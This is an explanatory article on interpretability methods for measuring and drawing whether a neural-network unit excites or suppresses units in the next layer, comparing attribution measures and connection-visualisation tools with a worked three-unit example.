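# Showing whether an active neuron excites or suppresses the next layer

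## What an activation shows and what it leaves out

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small computing elements called units or neurons. For a given input, every unit outputs a single number, its activation. People who want to know how a network handled a photograph often start by looking at which units are active, how strongly, and what kind of image activates them. But an active unit can raise the activations of the units in the next layer that take its output, lower them, or raise some and lower others, and its own activation doesn't show which. Finding out requires a further set of numbers. Computing, drawing and checking these numbers is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

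### Units, weights and channels

In an image classifier, the first layer holds the colour values of the pixels, and the last layer holds a score for each possible label. The layers between them are called hidden layers. A hidden unit multiplies each activation it receives from the previous layer by a number specific to that connection, called the weight. It then adds up the products and another number, its bias, to get its pre-activation. The weights and biases are set during training and then stay fixed, while the activations change with every new image.

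An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the activation. A very common one is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. For a unit with three incoming connections the whole computation fits on two lines:

pre-activation = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + b

activation = the larger of 0 and the pre-activation

The a's are the activations of the sending units, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. In each connection, the sending unit is the source and the receiving unit is the target. Most hidden units are targets for the layer before and sources for the layer after.

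Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through an example with no biases and three sources whose activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One target has weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which give it an activation of 0.666. Another has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, which give a sum of about −3.02, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. Feucht and Bau write the weights as a matrix in which each row holds the weights into one target and each column holds the weights out of one source. The first column is 0.34, −1.22 and −3.33, so the first source pushes one target up and the other two down.

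Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which run the same learned detectors at every position of the image. Each detector is a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about ways of inspecting the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes such a layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel with its map of activations, while others mean a single position in that map, which is one cell of the cube. The single cell is the better unit for showing whether a neuron excites or suppresses a target, because a channel can raise a target from one position and lower it from an adjacent one.

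### Receptive field and projective field

A unit's activation depends on the earlier activations, its incoming weights and its bias, but not on its outgoing weights. In a feedforward network, reversing the sign of all of a unit's outgoing weights would leave its activation unchanged on every image but reverse its effect on every unit it feeds into.

In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is the pattern of inputs that drives it. For a cell in the visual cortex, this might be a bright bar at a certain angle in a certain place. Writers on deep learning also use the term more loosely, for the patch of the image that can affect a unit. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) introduced the term "projective field" for the connections a neuron makes with neurons in later stages of processing. They argued that receptive fields alone are a poor guide to a neuron's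 function.

Their evidence came from a small network that judged the curvature of a surface from its shading. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) describe it in detail in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, the notes for a short course. The network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units, and it learned from 2,000 images of curved surfaces under varying light. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. By then, most of the hidden units had developed receptive fields with a preferred orientation, much like those of visual cortex cells that researchers commonly took for edge and bar detectors.

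The training images contained only shading, with no sharp boundaries, although on that evidence one would call the hidden units edge detectors too. Sejnowski and Lehky learned what the units did for the network by looking at their outgoing weights. Some hidden units distinguished between output units by the direction of the curvature, and others by its sign or size. One of the latter strongly inhibited the output units for convex surfaces, almost regardless of orientation. Sejnowski and Lehky cautioned that some receptive fields were irregular, and that groups of units might work together in ways that can't be seen in any single unit.

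The course notes also contain two drawings of the network that show the difference between a unit's activity and its effect. In one, each unit is a black square whose area grows with the unit's activity on a sample image. In the other, squares represent weights, white for excitatory and black for inhibitory. A reader cannot tell from the activity drawing which weights are excitatory and which are inhibitory.

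In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) return to the same two terms to study modern image classifiers. They treat a unit's contribution to the output as the combination of its receptive field and its projective field. They write that most interpretability methods study activations, which reflect only the receptive field.

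ReLU makes it easier to overlook that an activation doesn't show whether a unit excites or suppresses the next layer. ReLU activations are never negative, so a display that sorts units by activation or draws the more active ones larger, as some in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* do, contains no negative numbers. A viewer can easily mistake a large square for strong support for the network's conclusion. But an activation gives only the size of a unit's signal. The unit's effect on the next layer is its activation multiplied by the outgoing weight, so the weight determines the sign. Melander and colleagues, who measure effects on the network's final output, observe that a highly active unit can inhibit it, though those effects also depend on the layers in between.

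### A network with three sources and three targets

In a small example, a layer has three sources, A, B and C, whose activations on some image are 4, 2 and 1. They feed three targets, P, Q and R, which use ReLU and have zero bias. The weights from A, B and C are −0.5, 2 and 1 for P; 1, −1 and 0 for Q; and −1, 0.5 and 1 for R. A single output computes 2P − Q + 2R.

Multiplying each weight by its source's activation gives nine products, one for each pair of source and target. Each product is how much the source adds to the target's pre-activation, relative to a source activation of zero. This is the simplest signed contribution. A positive contribution excites the target, and a negative one suppresses it (often called "inhibiting").

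| Source | to P | to Q | to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (activation 4) | −0.5 × 4 = −2 | 1 × 4 = +4 | −1 × 4 = −4 |
| B (activation 2) | 2 × 2 = +4 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0.5 × 2 = +1 |
| C (activation 1) | 1 × 1 = +1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 = +1 |
| **Pre-activation** | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| **Activation after ReLU** | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The output is 2 × 3 − 2 + 2 × 0 = 4.

If a picture of the source layer sizes units by activation, A has four times the area of C and twice that of B. This correctly shows that A is the most active of the three, but not that A excites only Q and suppresses P and R. P is still the most active target in the next layer, because excitation from B and C outweighs the suppression from A. If the weight from A to P were +0.5 instead of −0.5, P would be 7 instead of 3 and the output would be 12 instead of 4, but the picture of A, B and C would be the same.

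The picture of the target layer is also incomplete. R appears blank, like a unit that received no signal, even though B and C each push it up by 1 and A pushes it down by 4. ReLU turns every negative pre-activation into zero, so the picture doesn't show A's suppression of R, which is the largest in the table.

The weights show what a source neuron would do if it were active, but its activation is also needed to know what it did on a particular image. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article on how to display the connections of image classifiers, compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program and calls them the fundamental thing to understand. With ReLU units, the sign of the weight determines whether an active source raises or lowers its target, because activations are never negative. (With an activation function that allows negative values, a negative activation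 and a negative weight together raise the target.) The size of the contribution, however, depends on both the weight and the activation. B's connection to P has twice the weight of A's connection to Q, but both contribute +4. Similarly, A's weight of −0.5 takes as much away from P as B's weight of −1 takes away from Q. On an image where A's activation is zero, all three of A's contributions disappear, although its weights are unchanged.

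A cannot be classed as simply excitatory or suppressive, because its connection to Q is excitatory and its connections to P and R are suppressive. These terms describe connections, so any claim that a unit excites or suppresses has to name the target. A unit's effect on the next layer can also differ in sign from its effect on the final output. A excites Q, for example, but Q lowers the output because it enters with a weight of −1. Melander and colleagues similarly caution that the sign of their own measurements gives the net impact on the output, not the polarity of any weight.

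### The contrast with biological neurons

Readers from neuroscience may find this odd, because textbooks describe neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. This classification follows Dale's principle. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state it in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, each biological neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it projects to. This is because a neuron releases the same type of neurotransmitter at all its synapses, and the transmitter largely determines the sign. Glutamate typically excites the receiving neuron, and GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid) typically inhibits it.

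Biologists treat this as a rule of thumb. It fits the cortex well, where almost all neurons either release glutamate and excite their targets or release GABA and inhibit them, according to *Paradoxical network excitation by glutamate release from VGluT3+ GABAergic interneurons*. But some neurons release both transmitters, as *Analytical approaches to examine gamma-aminobutyric acid and glutamate vesicular co-packaging* describes, and can therefore both excite and inhibit their targets.

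Artificial networks also have excitation and inhibition, but no rule gives all of a unit's outgoing weights the same sign. A negative weight reduces the target's summed input, and *Tutorial* (2018), an introduction to networks of spiking model neurons, likens it to an inhibitory synapse. *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) explains that programmers usually start a network with random weights centred on zero, about as many negative as positive, and that training then adjusts each weight without regard to the others leaving the same unit.

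A common way to impose the rule is to write the weight matrix as a product W = QD, where Q contains no negative numbers and D is a diagonal matrix with a single +1 or −1 for each source. Each column of W holds the outgoing weights of one source, so all the nonzero weights in a column have the same sign. In the network above, the columns are (−0.5, 1, −1) for A, (2, −1, 0.5) for B and (1, 0, 1) for C, so only C follows the rule.

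Papers differ on whether the constraint reduces performance. *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* reports that it usually does, slightly. Wang and colleagues agree that earlier constrained networks often trained badly, and attribute this partly to fixing each unit's sign before training. They let the signs be learned during training, and their constrained network matched an unconstrained one on a set of 20 simulated cognitive tasks. This is encouraging, but they used recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, and the tasks are very different from sorting photographs. Most artificial networks still use unconstrained units.

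A drawing of this network needs a sign for each of the nine source-target pairs. A layer of 500 sources, each connected to all 500 targets, needs 250,000 signs. If Dale's principle held, A, B and C would need only one sign each, and a picture of activations could give each unit the same colour on every image, red for excitatory or blue for inhibitory.

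## Computing the signed effect of one unit on another

One way to measure a source's effect on a target is to multiply a weight by an activation. Researchers also use gradients, removal and several methods that compare the image with a baseline. These methods measure different things, so they can give different values for the same source, target and image without any of them being wrong. In the small network, A's effect on R ranges from −4 to 0, depending on the method.

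In every case, the researcher first runs the image through the network, records the activations, and chooses a source, a target and a baseline for the source. The researcher also chooses whether to measure the target before or after its activation function. In the formulas below, a is the source's activation, w is the weight from the source to the target, z is the target's pre-activation and y is the target's activation. The baseline is zero in the first examples.

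### Weights and gradients

The simplest measure is the product from the table of contributions, which gave −2 for A's effect on P, +4 for Q and −4 for R:

weight × activation = w × a

These values are exact because the products from all the sources, plus the bias, add up to z. They measure how much each source contributed to the sum, but not whether it changed the target's activation, because the ReLU comes afterwards.

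The second measure replaces the weight with the gradient, the rate at which the target's activation changes when the source changes slightly:

gradient × activation = (∂y/∂a) × a

For a ReLU target in the next layer, the gradient equals the weight if z is positive and zero if z is negative. P and Q are both active, so A's effects on them are again −2 and +4. R's pre-activation is −2. Changing A by 0.1 in either direction would move it to −2.1 or −1.9, and R would stay at zero, so the gradient and the product are both 0. This correctly shows that a small change in A would not change R, but it would be wrong to conclude that A isn't keeping R off.

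*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the same problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Gradients can also overstate an input's effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU unit with a bias of −10. While its input is below 10, gradient × activation gives the input a contribution of 0. Just above 10, the contribution jumps to slightly more than 10, but the bias contributes −10, so the unit's activation is barely above zero. Jumps like this help explain why Melander and colleagues describe gradient × activation as prone to noisy fluctuations.

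Gradients are much more practical when the target is several layers after the source. No single weight connects the two, but standard software can compute the gradient through everything in between. One backward pass gives the gradient of a target with respect to every source in a layer.

### Removal

Removal compares the target's activation with what it would have been if the source had been at its baseline and the other sources had stayed the same:

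removal effect = y − (y with the source at its baseline)

Between adjacent layers, this takes little compute, because we can subtract w × a from z and apply the ReLU to the result instead of running the whole network again. Without A, P's pre-activation would be 5 instead of 3, so A's effect on P is −2, as before. R's pre-activation would be +2 instead of −2, so R would rise from 0 to 2, and A's effect on it is −2. Q's pre-activation would fall from 2 to −2, so Q would fall from 2 to 0, and A's effect on it is +2.

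The ReLU causes both differences from weight × activation. A subtracts 4 from R's sum. The first 2 cancel the excitation from B and C, and the other 2 push the sum below zero, where R's activation stays at zero. A also adds 4 to Q's sum, but the first 2 only offset B's suppression and don't raise Q's activation. P stays above zero with or without A, so all three measures give the same effect for it.

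Removal comes closest to what people usually mean when they say that one unit suppresses another, but it has two weaknesses. First, the effects needn't add up to the unit's activation. On Q, the removal effects of A, B and C are +2, −2 and 0, which sum to 0, although Q's activation is 2. Second, removal can miss the effect of redundant sources. Suppose a fourth source also took 4 away from R. With either suppressor gone, the other would still keep R at zero, so removing them one at a time would give both an effect of 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje make the same point about saturation. If two inputs are each enough to drive an output to its maximum, removing one changes nothing.

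Setting a source to zero may also create a combination of activations that the network never produces on real images. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, remove single connections by setting the source to zero and keeping the new value for only one target. They acknowledge that this may take the network outside its normal range of activations, but find that it works in practice.

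Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, avoid choosing a single replacement value. They treat the removed unit as unknown, average the target over the values the unit might plausibly have had, and subtract that average from the target's actual activation:

activation difference = y − Σ p(v | the other units) × (y with the source at v)

The sum runs over the possible values v, and p is the probability of each value given the other units in the layer. Suppose that when B is 2 and C is 1, A is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4. R would then be 2, 0 or 0, which averages about 0.67, so A's effect on R is about −0.67. Its effects on P and Q are −1 and about +1.33. The signs are the same as with plain removal, but the effects are smaller because A would have been active anyway on some of the plausible images. Setting A to its average value of 2 instead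 would make R 0, so A would wrongly appear to have no effect on R.

Estimating p is difficult. Zintgraf and colleagues compare two methods, using patches of pixels as the sources. The simpler one takes replacement values from other images and ignores the surrounding pixels. The other predicts plausible values from the neighbouring pixels, which gave maps that concentrated more on the object. Ten samples per patch were enough, but analysing one image still took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network. The formula applies equally to hidden units, although their illustrations of hidden layers show how pixels raise or lower units rather than how units affect one another. Predicting a removed hidden unit from its neighbours can leave its effect without a sign. If B and C predicted A perfectly, the only plausible value would be 4, and A's effect on every target would be zero, even though its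 weights and activation are the same.

### Integrated gradients and neuron conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with flat stretches by using the gradient at many points instead of one. It moves all the sources together in a straight line from their baselines a′ to their actual values, and averages the gradient along the way:

integrated gradient of source i = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂aᵢ) dα

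α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values, and the gradient is taken at each point in between. In practice, a computer adds up a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300, while Melander and colleagues use 10. The contributions of all the sources then add up to the difference between the target's activation and its baseline activation, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

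Integrated gradients doesn't show A's suppression of R. When all the sources rise from zero in proportion, R's pre-activation falls linearly from 0 to −2. R stays off throughout, so its gradient is zero and A's contribution to it is 0. A's contributions to P and Q are −2 and +4. For ReLU layers without biases, integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient × activation. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the biases as part of the input, then use this equality to skip the integration.

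The result would change if R had a bias of +1. R's activation would then be 1 at the baseline and fall to 0 halfway along the line. The gradient with respect to A would be −1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so A's contribution would be −2. B and C would contribute +0.5 each, for a total of −1, which matches R's fall from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients can therefore show suppression only if the target is active at some point along the line.

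Removal is the same calculation along a different path. If B and C are held at 2 and 1 while A rises, R falls from 2 to 0 by the time A reaches 2 and stays there. The gradient is −1 over the first half of A's rise, so A's contribution is −2, the same as the removal effect.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed their method to credit a network's output to its pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend it to hidden units with a measure called conductance, the part of the pixels' credit that flows through one unit:

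conductance of h = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The x's are the pixels of the image, the x′'s are the pixels of a baseline image (often black), h is the hidden unit and F is the target. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the score of a label as F, but a unit in a later layer can take its place. They found conductance so slow to compute that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then showed that conductance equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that its units take as the image changes from the baseline to the actual one. This form requires only ordinary gradient operations.

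This path is usually not straight, because units don't all rise in proportion as a picture brightens, and the order in which they rise can change the result. If B and C reached their full values before A began to rise, R would climb to 2 and A would then bring it back down, giving A a conductance of −2. If A rose first, R would never become active and A's conductance would be 0. Neither value is more correct, so a conductance of 0 on a silent target is weak evidence that the source did not help silence it.

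### DeepLIFT and the separation of positive and negative parts

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's DeepLIFT method compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Its basic requirement comes from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which defines one neuron's contribution to another so that the contributions from a full set of non-redundant sources add up to the target's difference from its reference value. A source's contribution to the target's pre-activation z is w × (a − a′), where w is the connecting weight and a and a′ are the source's actual and reference activations. To get the contribution to the target's output y, the Rescale rule multiplies this by the change in y divided by the change in z.

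On R, the change in z is −2 and the change in y is 0, so the Rescale rule gives A a contribution of 0, as integrated gradients does. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the two methods are the same within a single layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives general conditions under which both methods and gradient × input are equal or close. Over several layers, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients can differ, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can then give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. That is a serious objection to using DeepLIFT on a whole network, but it doesn't apply to a single connection between adjacent layers.

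DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule does register A's effect on R. It adds up the positive products and the negative products separately, and measures the effect of each group twice, once on its own and once with the other group present. If p is the positive total, n is the negative total and f is the ReLU, then for a target with no bias and a reference of zero:

effect of the positive part = ½[f(p) − f(0)] + ½[f(p + n) − f(n)]

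effect of the negative part = ½[f(n) − f(0)] + ½[f(p + n) − f(p)]

For R, p is 2 (from B and C) and n is −4 (from A). The negative part has no effect on its own, because R would be at zero anyway. With the positive part present, it lowers R from 2 to 0. The average of these two effects is −1, which is A's contribution. B and C share +1 in proportion to their products, so each gets +0.5. The three contributions sum to R's activation of 0.

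| Measure of A's effect | on P | on Q | on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × activation | −2 | +4 | −4 |
| Gradient × activation | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, or DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Removal | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule | −1 | +3 | −1 |

RevealCancel is the only measure in the table that shows the suppression of R and also adds up to each target's activation. Its averaging comes from the Shapley value, which in game theory credits each participant with its average effect over every order in which the participants could join. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right way to share credit. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients credits the smaller input with the entire output, while RevealCancel divides the credit equally. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje call the integrated gradients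 result misleading because both inputs matter. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

There is a stronger case for equal sharing when the goal is to show suppression, because it still shows the opposing inputs when the target is at zero. However, it can magnify noise. If small positive and negative inputs to a silent unit are only noise, RevealCancel still gives them contributions, whereas the Rescale rule gives them zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje found that RevealCancel did better than Rescale on handwritten digits, but on simulated DNA sequences they got cleaner results with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

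### Before or after the activation function

All the disagreements in the table come from the ReLU. Every method gives −2, +4 and −4 when the effects are measured at the pre-activation with a zero baseline. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies what inhibits the units of an image classifier. It also measures its targets at the pre-activation, and it totals the excitatory and inhibitory contributions separately.

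A can contribute negatively to R's pre-activation without changing R's output. On an image where A is 4 and B and C are both zero, A's contribution is still −4, but R's output would be zero even without A. The removal effect is therefore 0, compared with −2 on the original image. Hamblin and colleagues argue that this difference is the key to understanding inhibition. Since the ReLU discards negative values, making them large doesn't help the network. Negative weights are useful on images that also excite the unit, because without them the unit would respond when it shouldn't.

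Activation functions that flatten out at the top cause a different problem. Suppose an output squeezes the sum of two inputs into the range from 0 to 1, with a value of 0.5 when both inputs are zero. If the inputs are 50 and 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although each adds twice as much to the sum as the 50 did. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, who give this example, recommend measuring contributions to the sum instead of the output in such cases.

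Measuring an effect after ReLU instead of before it can reduce the effect to zero but can't reverse its sign. The sign can reverse with some other activation functions, such as GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. In part of that dip, a source that raises the pre-activation lowers the activation.

### Zero or average baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse every sign. With a baseline a′, a source's contribution to the pre-activation is

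w × (a − a′)

Suppose A's average activation over many images is 5. Its activation of 4 is then one below average, and measured from that average, its contributions to P, Q and R change from −2, +4 and −4 to +0.5, −1 and +1. A still suppresses R compared with being off, but it does so less than usual, which counts as a positive contribution when the baseline is its average. A reader who sees a red line from A to R can't tell which comparison it shows unless the caption gives the baseline.

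Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje suggest choosing a reference input by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-zero (black) image, since the background of those images is black. For DNA they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over several shuffled versions of the sequence. They ran the reference input through the network and used each hidden unit's activation as its baseline. Because of biases, a hidden unit can be active even on a black image, so its baseline can be nonzero. Weight × activation and gradient × activation implicitly fix the baseline at zero.

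### Negative activations and batch normalisation

If a source's activation can be negative, the sign of the weight alone doesn't determine whether the source raises or lowers the target. A source at −1 with a weight of +2 adds −2 to the target's sum, so it lowers the target despite the positive weight. The sign of a contribution is the sign of the weight times the sign of the difference between the source's activation and its baseline.

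Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which a measure gets the sign wrong. An input of 1 gives a hidden unit an activation of −1, and the output copies the unit. The unit has lowered the output from 0 to −1, and its conductance is −1. An earlier measure, internal influence, gives +1 because it averages the gradient without multiplying it by the change in the unit. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, make the related point that the sign of a partial derivative carries a different kind of information from the sign of a removal effect. The gradient's sign shows which way the target would move if the source increased, while the removal effect's sign shows which way the source's actual value has already moved it.

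Many image classifiers also contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer. In a trained network it usually comes between the weighted sum and the ReLU, and turns z into

γ × (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are a stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. The weight that counts is then w × γ/σ. Because γ can be negative, this step can reverse the sign of every connection into a target. If γ were −0.5 and σ were 1 for Q, A's weight of +1 would become −0.5, and A would suppress Q instead of exciting it. The formula also adds a constant that belongs to no source. That may be why Hamblin and colleagues, who checked whether gradient-based contributions add up to the target's value, found that batch normalisation spoils the sum. If the step comes after the ReLU instead, the values that reach the next layer can be negative, and the rule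 for negative activations applies.

### Convolutions

In a convolutional layer, a source channel and a target channel share a whole grid of weights, the kernel, with one weight for each position of the source relative to the target. *Visualizing Weights* describes the weights between two such layers as an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small two-dimensional grid that can contain both positive and negative numbers. Each cell of the grid needs its own product:

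contribution = (weight at that offset) × (source activation at that offset)

Suppose a kernel has a weight of −1 for a source just to the left of the target and +1 for a source just to the right. A source unit in column 5 with an activation of 4 is to the left of the target in column 6, so it lowers that target by 4. It is to the right of the target in column 4, so it raises that target by 4. Summing the kernel's weights would give zero and make the two channels look unconnected.

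Trained networks contain many kernels of this kind. The high-low frequency detectors in *Visualizing Weights* respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, and fine texture excites them on one side and inhibits them on the other. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, cite a car detector from *Zoom In* (2020). Wheels below and windows above excite it, while wheels above and windows below inhibit it. The wheel channel's effect on the car detector therefore has no single sign. Melander and colleagues sum contributions over all positions to get one number per channel, but they separate positive from negative contributions before comparing excitation with inhibition.

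### Which measure to use

- For a picture of two adjacent layers, use weight × activation at the pre-activation, with a zero baseline. It is exact, needs no extra runs of the network, and shows A's pull on R even though R is blank.
- To find out what a target would have done without a source, use removal, and measure after the ReLU. If the source is rarely zero on real images, draw replacement values from other images and average the results. (Removal measured at the network's output is a separate test, since later layers can change the effect.)
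- If several sources may be keeping the same target off, remove them together, or use RevealCancel. Removing them singly can make all of them look irrelevant.
- For a target several layers away, use conductance, with gradient × activation as a quick first look. Don't treat a zero from either as proof that a source had no effect on a silent target.
- Use a zero baseline to show what an active unit does compared with being off, and an average baseline to show what is unusual about a particular image. Give the baseline in the caption.
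- If sources can be negative, colour each connection by the sign of its contribution and never by the sign of its weight.
- If the network uses batch normalisation before the ReLU, multiply each weight by γ/σ first, and treat the remaining constant as a bias.
- In convolutional layers, calculate a separate contribution for every offset. If there is room for only one line between two channels, keep the positive and negative totals apart.
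- When averaging over many images, keep the signs. Bushnaq and colleagues average the squares of their contributions and take the root, which stops positive and negative values from cancelling but leaves only the strength of a connection.

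## Choosing which connections between two layers to show

A layer of n sources makes n × m signed contributions to a layer of m targets. The small network has nine, which fit in a table. Two layers of 512 channels have 262,144, before counting positions. With 3 × 3 kernels, each pair of channels is connected by nine weights, for a total of about 2.4 million. If each target channel also has a 14 × 14 map of activations, a single image produces about 460 million contributions.

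Nobody can read a drawing with that many lines. One solution is to combine all of a unit's connections into one score, but then the drawing no longer shows which targets the unit excites or suppresses. Other methods show only some of the connections or merge similar ones. They all need a rule for which connections matter, and several published rules discard the sign or leave out suppression.

### The strongest sources of one target

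Choosing a single target reduces the number of connections to consider from n × m to n. *Visualizing Weights* fixes a target channel, picks the source channels with the largest weights into it, and draws each kernel beside a picture of what its source detects. For a GoogLeNet channel that detects black and white at the centre of its patch, five sources are enough to show that the channel combines several simpler detectors that distinguish black and white from colour.

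A list of a target's largest weights may contain only one sign. If the five largest are all positive, the target appears to have no suppressors. Listing the strongest sources of each sign avoids this. For P, the strongest exciter is B (+4) and the strongest suppressor is A (−2). For Q, they are A (+4) and B (−2). For R, B and C tie as the strongest exciters (+1 each), and A is the only suppressor (−4). Showing five sources of each sign for every target would take 5,120 lines between two layers of 512 channels, about 2% of all the connections. That is too many for one picture, but ten lines for one target are easy to read.

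The remaining 98% could still matter. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights that are impractical to inspect, and leaves open how much they contribute. Suppose one source adds 20 to a target and 200 others each subtract 0.1. The target's pre-activation is zero, but a list of the five largest contributions would show one strong exciter and four negligible suppressors. Separate lists would add only one more suppressor. What would alert the reader is a note that the suppressors shown account for 2.5% of the total suppression. (Networks trained to have few connections have less of a tail, but most networks aren't trained that way.)

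### The largest connections in a layer

One way to show several targets at once is to rank all the connections between two layers by absolute size and keep the k largest. In the small network, the top three are A→Q (+4), A→R (−4) and B→P (+4).

This list leaves out A's suppression of P. A reader would conclude that A does not affect P, although removing A would raise P from 3 to 5. The list also omits B's suppression of Q, so Q appears to receive +4 when its pre-activation is 2.

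The nine contributions total 11 of excitation and 8 of suppression. The table shows how much of each remains under three rules.

| Rule | Connections shown | Excitation shown | Suppression shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest by absolute size | A→Q, B→P, A→R | 8 of 11 | 4 of 8 |
| Two largest of each sign, with ties | A→Q, B→P, A→R, A→P, B→Q | 8 of 11 | 8 of 8 |
| Largest of each sign for each target, with ties | B→P, A→P, A→Q, B→Q, B→R, C→R, A→R | 10 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

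Ranking by absolute size treats positive and negative contributions alike, so it keeps A→R, but it loses half the suppression because that half comes from medium-sized connections. If a layer's excitation comes from a few large contributions and its suppression from many small ones, a single ranking shows mostly excitation, and vice versa. It can also leave a target with no lines if all its incoming contributions are small.

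Ranking by weight would ignore the activations and give a different list, with B→P first and five other connections tied for second place.

### Counting connections over many images

The strongest connections on one photograph may be weak on the next. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, present an interactive system that summarises the connections GoogLeNet uses for a whole class of images. They applied it to ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Summit calculates the links between two layers in four steps:

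1. It convolves a source channel's activations with the part of the target's kernel that reads that channel. The result is a map of how much the source adds to or subtracts from the target at each position.
2. It takes the maximum of this map as the source's influence on the target.
3. For each target, it gives one count to each of the five sources with the largest influence.
4. It adds up the counts over all the images in the class, so the weight of a link is a number of images.

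This procedure doesn't show negative influence. The map in the first step has positive and negative values, but a source that lowers the target in one place and has no effect elsewhere gets a maximum of zero. If it lowers the target by 10 in one place and raises it by 1 in another, its influence is +1. The third step picks the largest values, not the largest absolute values. A suppressor could get a count only if fewer than five sources had a larger influence, and the count would not record its sign.

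With two sources per target instead of five, Summit's rule would count B and C for P, A and C for Q, and B and C for R. It would therefore count C→Q, which contributes nothing, but not A→R, the strongest suppression in the network.

Hohman and colleagues mention two alternatives to the maximum. Summing the map would keep the sign of the net effect, but excitation in one place could cancel suppression in another. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squares) would detect strong suppressors but not distinguish them from exciters. They chose the maximum because they thought how strongly a feature appears matters more for classification than how many times it appears.

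To turn the counts into a drawing, Summit runs a version of PageRank, an algorithm for finding the important points in a graph, and keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one important channel detects hands holding a fish, and channels for scales, people and fish feed into it. GoogLeNet apparently recognises the tench partly by the anglers in the photographs. But the drawing can't show which channels suppress the "hands holding fish" channel when a person is holding something else. Showing them would require two counts per link, one of the images on which the source is among the target's strongest exciters and one of the images on which it is among the strongest suppressors. The second count would use the minimum of the map.

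### Bundling similar connections

A drawing can merge similar connections instead of dropping some. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a tool that does this. Its designers worked with six deep learning researchers, who complained of clutter when an early version drew every connection as a curve. Bundling nearby curves helped somewhat, but the researchers had little use for the bundles because connections in the same bundle could have very different weights.

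CNNVis therefore bundles connections by weight. It clusters the units in each layer, then averages the positive weights and the negative weights separately for each pair of clusters. Liu and colleagues keep the two averages separate because a single average could be close to zero even when the individual weights are large. In the small network, for example, if A and B form a cluster, their weights to Q of 1 and −1 would average to zero, and the cluster would seem to have no connection to Q. CNNVis would instead record averages of +1 and −1.

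CNNVis starts bundling from the strongest average weight, positive or negative, and selects the others of the same sign that are within a fixed tolerance of it. Among these, it looks for groups of source clusters that all connect to the same target clusters, and bundles each group's connections. It then removes those connections and repeats the process until the strongest remaining average falls below a threshold. Positive weights appear as green curves and negative weights as red curves, and the weak ones stay hidden unless the user asks for them.

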